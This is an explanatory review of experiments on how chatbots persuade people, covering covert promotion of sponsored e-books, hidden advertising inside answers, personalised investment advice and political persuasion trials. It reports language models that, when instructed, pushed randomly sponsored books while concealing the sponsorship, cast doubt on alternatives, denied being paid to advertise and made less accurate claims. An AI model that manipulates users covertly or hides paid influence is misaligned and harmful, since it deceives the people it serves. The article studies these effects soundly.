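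The Princeton University researchers recruited Americans who read e-books at least once a week for two preregistered experiments, one in January 2026 and one in February. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Most did so by talking to one of five language models. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The session, including the questionnaires, took about 11 minutes.

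### One book in five

When a shopper asked the chatbot for, say, fiction about the Second World War, it retrieved five books from the catalogue. A program then picked one of the five at random and marked it as sponsored.

Because the program picked the sponsored books at random, they suited shoppers as well as the other books did, on average. If the promotion had no effect, shoppers would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, however carefully they chose. A rate reliably above 20% must therefore come from the promotion.

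In January, one group used an ordinary search page with ten results, the top two of them sponsored. A second group talked to a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its neutral catalogue description. A third group saw the same layout, but the researchers had instructed the chatbot to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention sponsorship.

In February, the researchers warned a fourth group that its persuasive chatbot would promote some products, and they put a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. They told a fifth group's chatbot to persuade people without raising suspicion, for instance by keeping all its descriptions to a similar length. Each group had about 400 people.

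| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

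The search page's 22.4% could easily be chance. The chatbot that only placed the sponsored book first did slightly better than chance, but not reliably better than the search page. Telling the chatbot to persuade shoppers added another 34 percentage points with the same layout, so what it wrote about the books mattered far more than the chat format.

All five models steered people when told to. Among shoppers who got the persuasive chatbot without labels, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people used each model in that group, and the differences between models could be due to chance. The instructions for the two unlabelled persuasive chatbots also stated that participants had consented to deception, which may have made the models more likely to comply.

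### How the researchers scored noticing

After the shopping task, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of the books from their session and marked the ones the chatbot or search page had seemed to favour.

Detection accuracy is the share of a person's marked books that really were sponsored. Someone who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The figures in the table are averages of these scores, so 17.9% doesn't mean that exactly 17.9% of people spotted the sponsored books. In that group, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they marked were sponsored:

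0.223 × 0.801 = 17.9%

The scores are low mainly because most people reported no bias. Those who did report it usually knew which books the chatbot was pushing.

Some people will report bias whatever happens. About 11% did so even when only the order of the books favoured the sponsored ones, and those in the search group who reported bias picked out sponsored books hardly better than if they had guessed. In the group with the hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which was not reliably higher. But 68% of the books those people marked were sponsored, so some of them had clearly noticed the chatbot's bias.

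A "no" is harder to interpret, because only 39.9% of the fourth group reported bias even though everyone in it had received a warning and seen labels throughout. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's advice. Another possibility is that people didn't think of a labelled promotion as bias. If so, some shoppers in the unlabelled groups may also have noticed a sales pitch and answered no.

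The question was also about the recommendations, not about whether they had swayed the shopper's own choice.

### A hundred shoppers

Suppose 100 people shop with the persuasive, unlabelled chatbot. By the study's rounded figures, 61 would choose a sponsored book and 22 would report bias. But 27 of the 100 would have chosen a sponsored book if the chatbot had only placed it first, so subtracting 22 from 61 does not show that the chatbot manipulated 39 people without their noticing. If the persuasion put nobody off the sponsored books, it changed the choices of 34 people.

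Between 12 and 34 people in every 100 were influenced without reporting any bias. The figure is 12 if all 22 people who reported bias were among the 34 whose choices changed, and 34 if those 22 noticed the bias and resisted it. Even 12 in 100 is a large effect for one short conversation.

With the hidden persuasion, 41 of 100 people choose a sponsored book, 14 more than with placement alone, and 15 report bias. Those 15 could include all 14 whose choices changed, in which case nobody was influenced without reporting bias. That is unlikely, given how many people report bias when there is no persuasion, but the researchers don't break down the choices by who reported bias, so it remains possible.

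Telling the model to hide its aim reduced both its influence and the chance of detection. Compared with placement alone, the openly enthusiastic chatbot changed 34 choices in 100 and led about 12 more people in 100 to report bias. The hidden version changed 14 and led about four more to report it, though an increase that small could be due to chance. For both versions, roughly one extra person reported bias for every three whose choice changed. Judging by these figures, the instruction mostly made the chatbot less persuasive rather than better disguised.

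### A label that changed little

With labels and a warning, 55.5% of people chose sponsored books, compared with 61.2% without them. That difference could be due to chance, since the uncertainty runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of almost four. The experiment leaves open whether labels help, but it shows that they didn't come close to cancelling the persuasion, because people using the labelled chatbot still chose sponsored books twice as often as people influenced by placement alone. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part in different months, so they weren't randomly assigned within one experiment.

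Williams-Ceci and Naaman's warnings about biased autocomplete made no difference either. But it can be sensible for a book shopper to ignore a sponsorship label, because the sponsored novel may still be the one they would enjoy most. The chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, although the sponsored books had been picked at random.

Labels on a search page separate the advertisement from everything else, and disclosure rules modelled on them depend on the same separation. In a conversation, the chatbot describes all five books, including the four that nobody is promoting. Shoppers can't tell from a "Sponsored" label beside the fifth that the other four descriptions are part of the sales effort too.

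### Doubts about the other four

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues used three language models to check every description for 11 tactics. They counted a tactic only when all three models agreed it was present, and compared how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and other books.

The unlabelled persuasive chatbot gave inflated praise to sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than to other books. It also linked sponsored books to the shopper's tastes 65 percentage points more often, with sentences such as "Since you loved The Goldfinch, you'll feel right at home". Demonstrably false claims in favour of the sponsored book were rare.

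Caveats such as "it has its moments, but it's not for everyone" were 55 points more common for the other books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested were 42 points more common. These examples come from the researchers' guide for classifying the tactics.

For each tactic, the researchers then estimated how much more likely a shopper was to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used the tactic as one-sidedly as possible than when it treated all the books equally. They held the other tactics constant.

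| Tactic | Increase in sponsored choices that went with it |
|---|---|
| Raising doubts about the alternatives | 20.9 points |
| Describing the alternatives flatly | 18.9 points |
| Linking the sponsored book to the shopper's tastes | 11.8 points |

Inflated praise had no detectable link with success. However, nearly every conversation contained it, which left few conversations without it for comparison.

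These are associations, because each model chose its tactics in response to the conversation. Suppose a shopper asks for a funny crime novel and the random draw picks the only funny one of the five. The chatbot can truthfully say that it fits the request and that the others are rather grim, but the shopper would probably have chosen it anyway. If the draw picks a memoir about grief instead, the chatbot has far fewer true selling points to use. The tactics would therefore be correlated with sales even if they had no effect.

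The links also became less certain when the researchers controlled for the length and wording of the descriptions. The estimates stayed positive, but none of the three tactics was then statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Other researchers have varied personalization experimentally, which is a better way to test whether it persuades people.

The chatbot told to hide its aim used the tactics less. The gap in personalization fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 to eight. Despite the instruction about length, its descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer on average than those of other books, compared with 67 words longer for the more open version. The difference in tactics statistically accounted for a little over half of the hidden version's loss of influence.

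If raising doubts about the alternatives did cause some of the sales, it could help explain why so few people reported bias. A remark that a book starts slowly sounds more candid than praise, and the shopper may not connect it with the praise for the book next to it.

### When shoppers learned the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, and the differences could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people talked into a book they didn't want should have readily taken the money.

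Another possible explanation is that steered shoppers cared as little about their books as everyone else did. In every group, most people gave up a book worth about seven dollars for one dollar, so few can have cared much about their choice. People are presumably easiest to steer when they have little at stake, so the result may not carry over to choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment. The researchers note that they tested only e-books and that costlier purchases may be different.

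The researchers then revealed which books they had marked as sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, and by 3.2 points in the chat with placement only. The fall of 1.2 points in the search group could be due to chance. With the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and five people switched from the dollar to the book.

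Some people therefore valued a book less once they knew how the chatbot had sold it, which fits the theory of reactance. But the labelled group reacted just as strongly, even though the labels had already told them which books were sponsored. The researchers suggest that the explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, told people more than the labels had. Most people who had kept a book still kept it after the explanation. Even then, those who had used the persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as those who had used the search page (32.4% and 31.8%).

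### Liking the shop assistant

When the chatbot only placed the sponsored book first, people rated the shopping experience 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the search page. But a pleasant conversation by itself did little to make people choose the sponsored book. Chat raised sponsored choices by only 4.4 points, which could be chance.

The persuasive, unlabelled chatbot also scored 4.16, although it sold more than twice as many sponsored books as the chat with placement only. How much people enjoyed the chat therefore can't explain the difference in what they chose. This is close to the first outcome in the invented budgeting example, where the steering changed people's choices but not their ratings.

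This doesn't rule out a role for rapport. The researchers didn't ask whether shoppers felt understood, and the shoppers weren't confiding personal troubles. A phrase like "Since you loved The Goldfinch" may persuade readers by making them feel known, or by giving them a good reason to expect that they will enjoy the book. The experiment didn't include an equally persuasive but impersonal chatbot, which could have separated these explanations.

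Each person also shopped only once. Someone who had enjoyed four of the chatbot's earlier recommendations might accept the fifth with less thought, while someone who had disliked them might start to suspect that they were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues consider both possible. The experiment also promoted books at random, whereas a real advertiser could match its products to each person's tastes, so commercial steering might work better than it did in the experiment.

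### Advertisements inside the answer

People who enter a bookshop expect someone to sell them something, but Mira wasn't shopping when the chatbot suggested a budgeting service. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 179 participants who weren't shopping either. They used a chatbot for everyday tasks, such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. The University of Michigan researchers told them that the study was about the chatbot's personality.

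About a third of the participants used a chatbot without advertisements. Another third used one that advertised products within its answers without saying so. The rest used the same advertising chatbot, but with a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an advertisement. In each group, about half used GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5.

The advertising program assigned each request to one of 576 topics, picked one of that topic's ten products at random, and told the model to work it into the answer where relevant. It also used the conversation to build a profile of the user. Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* gives an example of how much a simple request can reveal: someone who wants recipes for a quick weeknight dinner may be a working parent. The chatbot advertised products about eight times per conversation.

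Between 67% and 88% of the participants who received advertisements, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but they didn't necessarily recognise them as advertising. One person saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were "popular and trustable sources". About half of those whose answers carried the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and at most four people clicked on it.

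People rated GPT-4o as more credible, helpful, convincing and relevant when it included unlabelled advertisements than when it had none. The "Sponsored" link lowered these ratings, but people still found the labelled version more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. People did not rate the older model higher when it included advertisements. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were only about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising.

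Better answers don't seem to explain the higher ratings. A model with the advertising instructions did about as well as usual on four of six standard tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming, and slightly worse on the other two. Another language model judged its answers on a seventh test and scored them lower in every category. Some participants mistook the product links for references, and one said the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". The advertisements may therefore have looked like evidence that the chatbot had done its research.

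This experiment is better evidence about what people notice than about what they buy. Only seven participants clicked a link in the answers, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to choose between products. They also didn't vary the chatbot's warmth or measure whether people felt understood.

Opinions became more negative when participants were asked about advertising. Some "felt angered and felt tricked", and 26 named manipulation as a drawback of advertising through chatbots. But asking about drawbacks encourages complaints, and participants whose chatbot had shown no advertisements complained too.

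Participants who became suspicious during the tasks mostly ignored the "Sponsored" link and questioned the chatbot instead. About 18 asked it about the advertising. One of them, who had read about the same seafood company three times, asked whether the chatbot was the company's "spokesbot". Another asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise and reported that it said no. Shoppers in the two unlabelled persuasion groups at Princeton would probably have learned no more by asking, because the researchers had instructed those chatbots never to disclose the sponsorship.

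## Which part persuades: tone, personal knowledge or the argument

The book experiment couldn't separate the effects of a chatbot's tone, its knowledge about the user and its arguments. To do that, researchers need chatbots that argue for the same thing with the same facts and differ only in their tone or their use of personal information. Two experiments from 2026 come close. Personal information made the chatbot more persuasive in one and less persuasive in the other, at least when its tone was neutral.

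### Ranking three drug companies

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, but participants knew them only as A, B and C. For each, they saw market data, an argument for buying and an argument against. Their first rankings covered all six possible orders, so there was no obvious right answer. They then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked them again.

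A program chose the chatbot's ranking by rotating through the six possible orders, so the ranking had nothing to do with the participant's own ranking or needs. The chatbot presented it as its own judgement. It gave its ranking, asked why the participant had preferred their top company, and conceded a strength of its own second choice before defending its first. It could use only facts that participants could see. It had to remind them from time to time that the decision was theirs, and it could not ask them to change their ranking.

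The researchers varied two features of the chatbot. One was style matching, in which it adapted its manner to the person's answers on a personality questionnaire. With a very extraverted person, for example, it was talkative and bold and used exclamation marks and emojis. Without style matching, it made plain statements in a flat tone.

The other feature was personalization. The chatbot received the person's age group, occupation, income, household, location and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about their life. It might say "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". To give an invented example, it might tell a teacher who lives alone that a sudden fall in Company B's shares would be hard to absorb on one salary. Rahman and colleagues compare this to a feature ChatGPT introduced in June 2026, which lets users connect their financial accounts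 and save "financial memories".

The study had four groups of 60 participants. One group got style matching, one got personalization, one got both and one got neither. This two-by-two design lets researchers test each feature separately and see whether one changes the effect of the other. The published totals imply the following shares of people who changed their ranking.

| | Flat style | Matched style |
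|---|---|---|
| Without personal facts | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| With personal facts | 55.0% | 63.3% |

Across both styles, personal facts raised the share from 35.0% to 59.2%. Style matching raised it from 40.8% to 53.3%, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

People can change a ranking without following the chatbot, so the researchers also counted how many places each company in a participant's ranking was from its position in the chatbot's. The total for the three companies could be 0, 2 or 4. Because the chatbot's ranking was independent of the participant's, people who reshuffled the companies at random would, on average, end up no closer to it. Participants ended up 0.98 places closer on average without personal facts and 1.48 places closer with them. Style matching made no difference here (1.22 places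 with it and 1.25 without), so even if it made some people reconsider, it did not move their rankings further toward the chatbot's.

Rahman and colleagues found that the use of personal facts roughly doubled the odds that a person would move further towards the chatbot's ranking (odds ratio 2.04). This is a smaller effect than doubling the number of people who did so. For example, a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and doubling those odds gives 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with odds ratios from 1.23 to 3.38.

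Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings are hard to reconcile with that finding. The chatbot's top choice rose about 27 points relative to its bottom choice whether or not the chatbot used personal facts (27.6 and 27.4). The ordinary arguments shifted the ratings considerably, and personalization had no detectable additional effect. Perhaps the personal facts changed close decisions without making people much keener on any company, but the study did not test this.

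### Feeling influenced and moving anyway

After the second ranking, participants rated the chatbot on seven measures: reply quality, correctness of its ranking, intelligence, likeability, willingness to use it again, and two kinds of trust. Personalization had no detectable effect on any of them. Likeability was slightly lower with personal facts (4.00 out of 5, versus 4.19), but that could be chance. A company that tracked only such ratings would not have noticed that one version of its chatbot changed many more decisions than another.

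Rahman and colleagues cite other research in which people's ratings poorly predicted their decisions. In one study of financial advice, people felt more emotional trust in the adviser persona that gave worse advice. In another, the designs that best stopped people from relying too heavily on an AI system received the least favourable ratings. A third found that people rated models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, although those models changed people's opinions least. This is partly to be expected, since people who already agree with a model have little room to move towards its view.

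The flat ratings are also some evidence that rapport doesn't explain what happened with the shares. If personal facts had worked by making people warm to the chatbot, those people would probably have liked or trusted it more. But the researchers did not ask whether participants felt understood, and a person might feel understood by an adviser without rating it higher.

Participants largely noticed the chatbot's influence, unlike the shoppers in the book experiment, most of whom reported no bias. When the chatbot used personal facts, participants' sense that it had tailored its advice to their situation rose from 3.39 to 5.57 on a seven-point scale, and their sense that it had influenced their decision rose from 4.46 to 5.20. They still moved towards its ranking. However, they answered these questions after ranking the companies again, so some may have inferred that the chatbot had influenced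 them because they had just changed their minds.

People who notice an influence have a reason to resist it only if they object to it. Someone close to retirement has good reason to weigh risk differently from a 25-year-old, and may be glad of an adviser who takes that into account. But the chatbot would have used the same personal facts to defend any of the six rankings. Participants learned this only at the end of the experiment, and could not have discovered it by noticing that they were being influenced. On Klenk's account, this comes close to manipulation, because the researchers had the chatbot use personal facts to support its ranking whether or not those facts gave the person a reason to prefer it.

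Doubting the advice did not protect people from its influence either. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the chatbot's moved the most toward it, although they also tended to rate it as less correct. They had further to move, however, and covered no larger a share of the distance than others did. Knowing about investing may have made people slightly less likely to change their ranking. Of the self-described beginners and intermediate investors, 52.0% changed theirs, compared with 38.6% of those with more experience, though this difference was not significant after correction. The less experienced group also felt more influenced.

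The experiment is less informative about manner than about personal facts because the change in manner was much weaker. Style matching raised participants' ratings of how well the chatbot's way of communicating suited them by 0.51 points, whereas personal facts raised the corresponding rating by 2.18. Matching someone's style also differs from being warm, since a reserved person may get a reserved chatbot. Even the flat chatbot had access to participants' rankings of the companies and their reasons, and it acknowledged those reasons before arguing against them. Everyone therefore saw some sign that the chatbot was responding to what they had written, so the study can't show what happens when that is missing.

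### Compliments and emojis in a flooded city

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults to make a budget decision for an invented city, Harborview. The city faces worsening floods and plans to build barriers that adjust automatically when sensors predict rising water. Experts have assessed the project and recommend a budget for its risks, but this budget would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

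Participants then questioned an assistant, also based on GPT-5.4, instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone. It ended each answer by encouraging the participant to re-evaluate the budget, but it did not openly contradict the experts or recommend a decision.

The basic version gave a one-sentence answer and three bullet points in a neutral tone. The warm version added emojis and an opening compliment such as "Great question". The tailored version said it would base its explanation on the person's background, then used analogies and terms from their job, studies or hobbies. A fourth version was both warm and tailored.

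| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched to rejection, among those who first approved |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The neutral, untailored assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Making it only warm or only tailored reduced this effect by more than seven points. Making it both warm and tailored reduced the effect by about three points, which could be chance. The effect of each feature thus depended on whether the other was present, but the size of this interaction is very uncertain (anywhere from about two to 21 points). Averaged over all four versions, neither warmth nor tailoring made a reliable difference, so the experiment doesn't show that warmth generally makes a chatbot less persuasive.

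The decisions barely differed between the warm and neutral versions of the assistant. With the groups combined, 57.0% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the warm version, compared with 57.1% for the neutral one. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. The study had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so we can't tell exactly how many people would have changed their minds anyway, but the shift was heavily toward the assistant's position. People seem to have found the arguments convincing with or without the compliments.

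Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several reasons why warmth and tailoring might have made the assistant less persuasive. Emojis may have made it look less competent on a question that called for accuracy, and analogies unrelated to the budget may have diluted the arguments. References to a person's hobbies may have seemed out of place in a neutral answer but natural in a friendly one. Tailored answers were also easier to read and about 21 words longer. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant, though the interaction remained.

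Neither feature changed how much people trusted the assistant. People who rated it as more honest and unbiased were more likely to reject the budget. So were people who said they knew more about AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token", even though they rated the assistant as less honest and unbiased than others did. People more familiar with AI were therefore no more resistant, though people more familiar with investing may have been in the share experiment.

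The warmth in this study was superficial. "Great question" conveys none of the understanding, validation or caring in the Reis and Shaver model. The compliment was especially empty because the researchers had supplied questions for participants to ask, so the assistant was praising people for questions they hadn't written. Participants also hadn't confided anything, and a task about an imaginary city's budget gave them little reason to need emotional support.

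The warm assistants did seem warmer, scoring 5.41 out of 7 compared with 4.49 for the neutral ones. But even the neutral score was above the midpoint of the scale, so the comparison was between a fairly friendly assistant and a gushing one. Kirk and colleagues also found that the friendliest setting of their chatbot appealed less than a moderate one. The flood experiment is therefore evidence about superficial friendliness, but only weak evidence about feeling understood. Yazan and colleagues recommend that future studies create warmth through empathy and responsiveness.

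### Why personal facts helped in one case and not the other

Tailoring meant different things in the two experiments. A person's income, age and attitude to risk bear directly on which shares they should buy, so the chatbot could use these facts to argue for particular shares. Knowing that someone is a keen gardener might help an assistant explain how a sensor works, but being a gardener gives that person no reason to want a smaller flood budget. On this reading, personal information persuades people when it makes an argument more relevant to their decision, and merely mentioning their lives does little.

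Two other studies that Yazan and colleagues cite fit this explanation. People agreed with an AI system's advice more often in two of three tasks when it based its explanations on the criteria they used for their own decisions. When language models imitated the way participants' own social group spoke, participants relied on them less.

Participants also came to the tasks with different amounts of knowledge. The share buyers knew something about investing and had explained their first ranking, so the chatbot could tie its case to their existing priorities. Nobody had any history with Harborview, and participants in that task also had to weigh the assistant against a group of experts, whereas the share buyers had no rival adviser. People in the tailored flood groups were told beforehand that the assistant would use their background, while the share buyers had to notice this for themselves.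 Being told may have made some people more wary, although the warm, tailored assistant still did fairly well.

Whether a study detects an effect of tailoring can also depend on which outcome it measures. Personal facts changed how people ranked shares but not how likely they said they were to invest. In the flood experiment, tailoring changed people's confidence ratings but not their decisions.

Even so, the two experiments found different effects on decisions. Personal facts led an extra 24 people in every 100 to change their ranking of the shares. In the flood experiment, 55.3% of those who had first approved the budget switched after talking to a tailored assistant, compared with 58.9% after an untailored one. A rough calculation from these counts suggests that the true effect of tailoring in the flood experiment was between a 15-point drop and an eight-point rise. An effect as large as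 the one on shares is therefore unlikely there, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The relevance of the personal facts probably best explains the difference, but nobody has varied it within a single experiment. A researcher could test this by having a chatbot recommend the same shares to everyone, linking its case to people's income and plans in one group and to their hobbies in another. Personalization has often added little in political trials, which also suggests that its effect depends on how the chatbot uses the information.

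### A gloomy fundraiser

In a third experiment, reported in *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 adults in the European Union and the United Kingdom chatted for three minutes with "Alex", a chatbot raising funds for an invented wildlife charity. Alex ran on GPT-4o and had one of eight personalities, which combined optimism or pessimism, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

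Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities. The researchers had expected the optimistic versions to raise more, but the pessimistic ones raised slightly more, a difference of borderline statistical significance. People nevertheless rated the pessimistic versions as less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that people may have given money to relieve the bad mood caused by the gloomy chatbot. If so, an unpleasant conversation could influence people more than a pleasant one. But Genç and colleagues also found that people who felt better gave more, about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale, which does not fit that explanation well.

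Participants rated how close they felt to Alex on a seven-step scale of overlapping circles, and each step closer went with an extra €1.00 in donations. Greater trust also went with larger donations. These results don't show that rapport persuades, because participants rated closeness and trust after deciding how much to give. Giving more may have made them feel closer to Alex, and people who love animals may have been both more generous and fonder of a chatbot that spoke up for animals. When the researchers changed Alex's personality, the ratings changed but the donations hardly did.

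The experiment can't separate manner from argument as well as the other two can, because the versions of Alex also differed in what they said. The rational ones offered statistics, the emotional ones told personal stories, and the pessimistic ones had instructions never to mention hope. All of them could make up realistic data and stories to suit. Some of the personalities were also hard to recognise. In a separate check with 193 people, only about a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive Alex recognised it as submissive. The lack of a difference between authoritative and submissive versions is therefore weak evidence that authority doesn't matter.

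### How to test whether feeling understood persuades

None of these experiments deliberately made some people feel understood and others not. An experiment that did so could ask people like Mira to describe a real money problem to a chatbot, which would then recommend one of several services that suit them about equally well. As in the share and book experiments, a program should pick the service at random.

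With half of the participants, the chatbot would express understanding of what they said, accept how they felt and show concern. With the other half, it would be polite but would not address anything they had told it. It would then give both groups the same recommendation, with the same facts and about the same number of words. Neither version should flatter people or take their side in a quarrel, because any effect could then come from agreement.

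The researchers would also have to vary separately whether the recommendation used personal facts. If the chatbot tells Mira, "It sounds as though those envelopes frighten you," it shows her that it has understood her. If it adds, "This service opens and sorts your post," it uses the same fact to give her a reason to sign up. Either statement may persuade her, so the experiment needs versions with only one and a version with neither.

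Participants should rate how understood they feel before they hear the recommendation, since their choice might otherwise affect the rating. The choice should require them to give something up, and a comparison group should choose without any recommendation. Afterwards, the researchers should ask participants whether the chatbot favoured a particular service and, separately, whether it affected their decision.

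A study that separates the effects of tone, personal knowledge and argument would have to be large. If 30% of people followed the less responsive chatbot's advice and 40% followed the more responsive one's, researchers would need about 350 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more people to test whether responsiveness works better in combination with personal facts.

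Even then, people might follow a responsive chatbot because it seems capable, whether or not they feel understood, as the results of Kadambi and colleagues suggest. Testing another version that accurately summarises Mira's debts and deadlines but ignores how she feels about them could help separate these explanations. If people considered the two chatbots equally competent but followed the sympathetic one more often, that would be much stronger evidence that rapport influences them than any of these three experiments provides.

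## Large political trials: information against rapport

A chatbot may change people's minds mainly by giving them information. It can produce a dozen relevant claims about rail fares or housing in the time most people need to recall one, and someone may move towards its position because the case sounds strong, whether or not they feel understood. This is the main alternative to the idea that rapport persuades people. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from political experiments, which have been much larger than those on shares and flood barriers.

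*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them to agree, and then rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The positions covered 707 issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

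GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and the larger GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The advantage of conversation could come from rapport, but a conversation also has room for more arguments and for answers to a person's particular objections. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

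### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 points |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasiveness | +2.32 points |
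| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to "be persuasive" | +2.29 points |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 points |

The figure for size comes from all the models together. Companies refine their commercial models in different ways after the initial training, and among these models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

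For the second row, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, about the same as the older GPT-4o. The 2.32 points are the average gain for two such models. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

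Personal information added very little, even though the chatbots received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some conditions also their age, party and trust in AI. No method of using it added more than one point. Personal facts made much more difference to the rankings of drug companies, perhaps because they were more relevant to that decision. The untailored political chatbots could also respond to whatever people typed, so they still had some information about each person.

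### Instructions to listen first

In deep canvassing, a canvasser talks to voters on their doorsteps, asks about their views and experiences, listens without judging, and often shares a personal story before making any argument. In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published a field experiment in which these conversations durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. If rapport makes people easier to persuade, a chatbot that uses this method should be persuasive.

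Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. One set, modelled on deep canvassing, told the chatbot to draw out the person's views and listen to them before giving arguments. Another told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, and a basic version told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The information version shifted opinions by 10.60 points and the basic one by 8.34. The deep-canvassing version was significantly less persuasive than the basic one.

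This is the most direct evidence against rapport in the 2025 experiments, but it doesn't isolate the feeling of being understood. In a conversation of seven exchanges, a chatbot that asks questions in three of them has only four left for arguments. The listening instructions therefore probably also reduced the number of arguments, and any benefit from feeling heard would have had to offset that loss. A language model also can't talk about its own life as a canvasser can, so it has to invent a story or leave that part out.

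Chatbots with similar instructions have persuaded people in other experiments. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues based a chatbot's instructions on training materials from earlier canvassing research. They told it to listen actively, acknowledge emotions and "build rapport through vulnerability", and also to answer counterarguments. In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, the chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower university fees that American states charge their residents. It raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that increase remained after five weeks.

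A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case did equally well (0.35 and 0.20 points). The teacher couldn't listen to viewers, so the chatbot should have beaten him if being listened to made people much easier to persuade. However, the researchers had picked this video because it had worked unusually well before. In a second experiment on three issues, the chatbot did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Neither experiment included a chatbot that concentrated on facts, so they can't show whether the rapport instructions made the chatbot more or less persuasive.

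### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations and had human fact-checkers check its work. They call the number of claims in a conversation its information density. Instructions that produced more claims tended to shift opinions further, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instructions, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness that the researchers could explain.

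The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. A chatbot told to cite evidence may also sound more expert or confident, and either could persuade people. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was strong (0.76), but with only eight sets to compare, it was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99.

More persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. A model with access to web search rated 81% of all the claims accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, the share fell to 62%, from 78% under the other instructions, probably because a model that has to find 25 supporting facts runs out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information,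 it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

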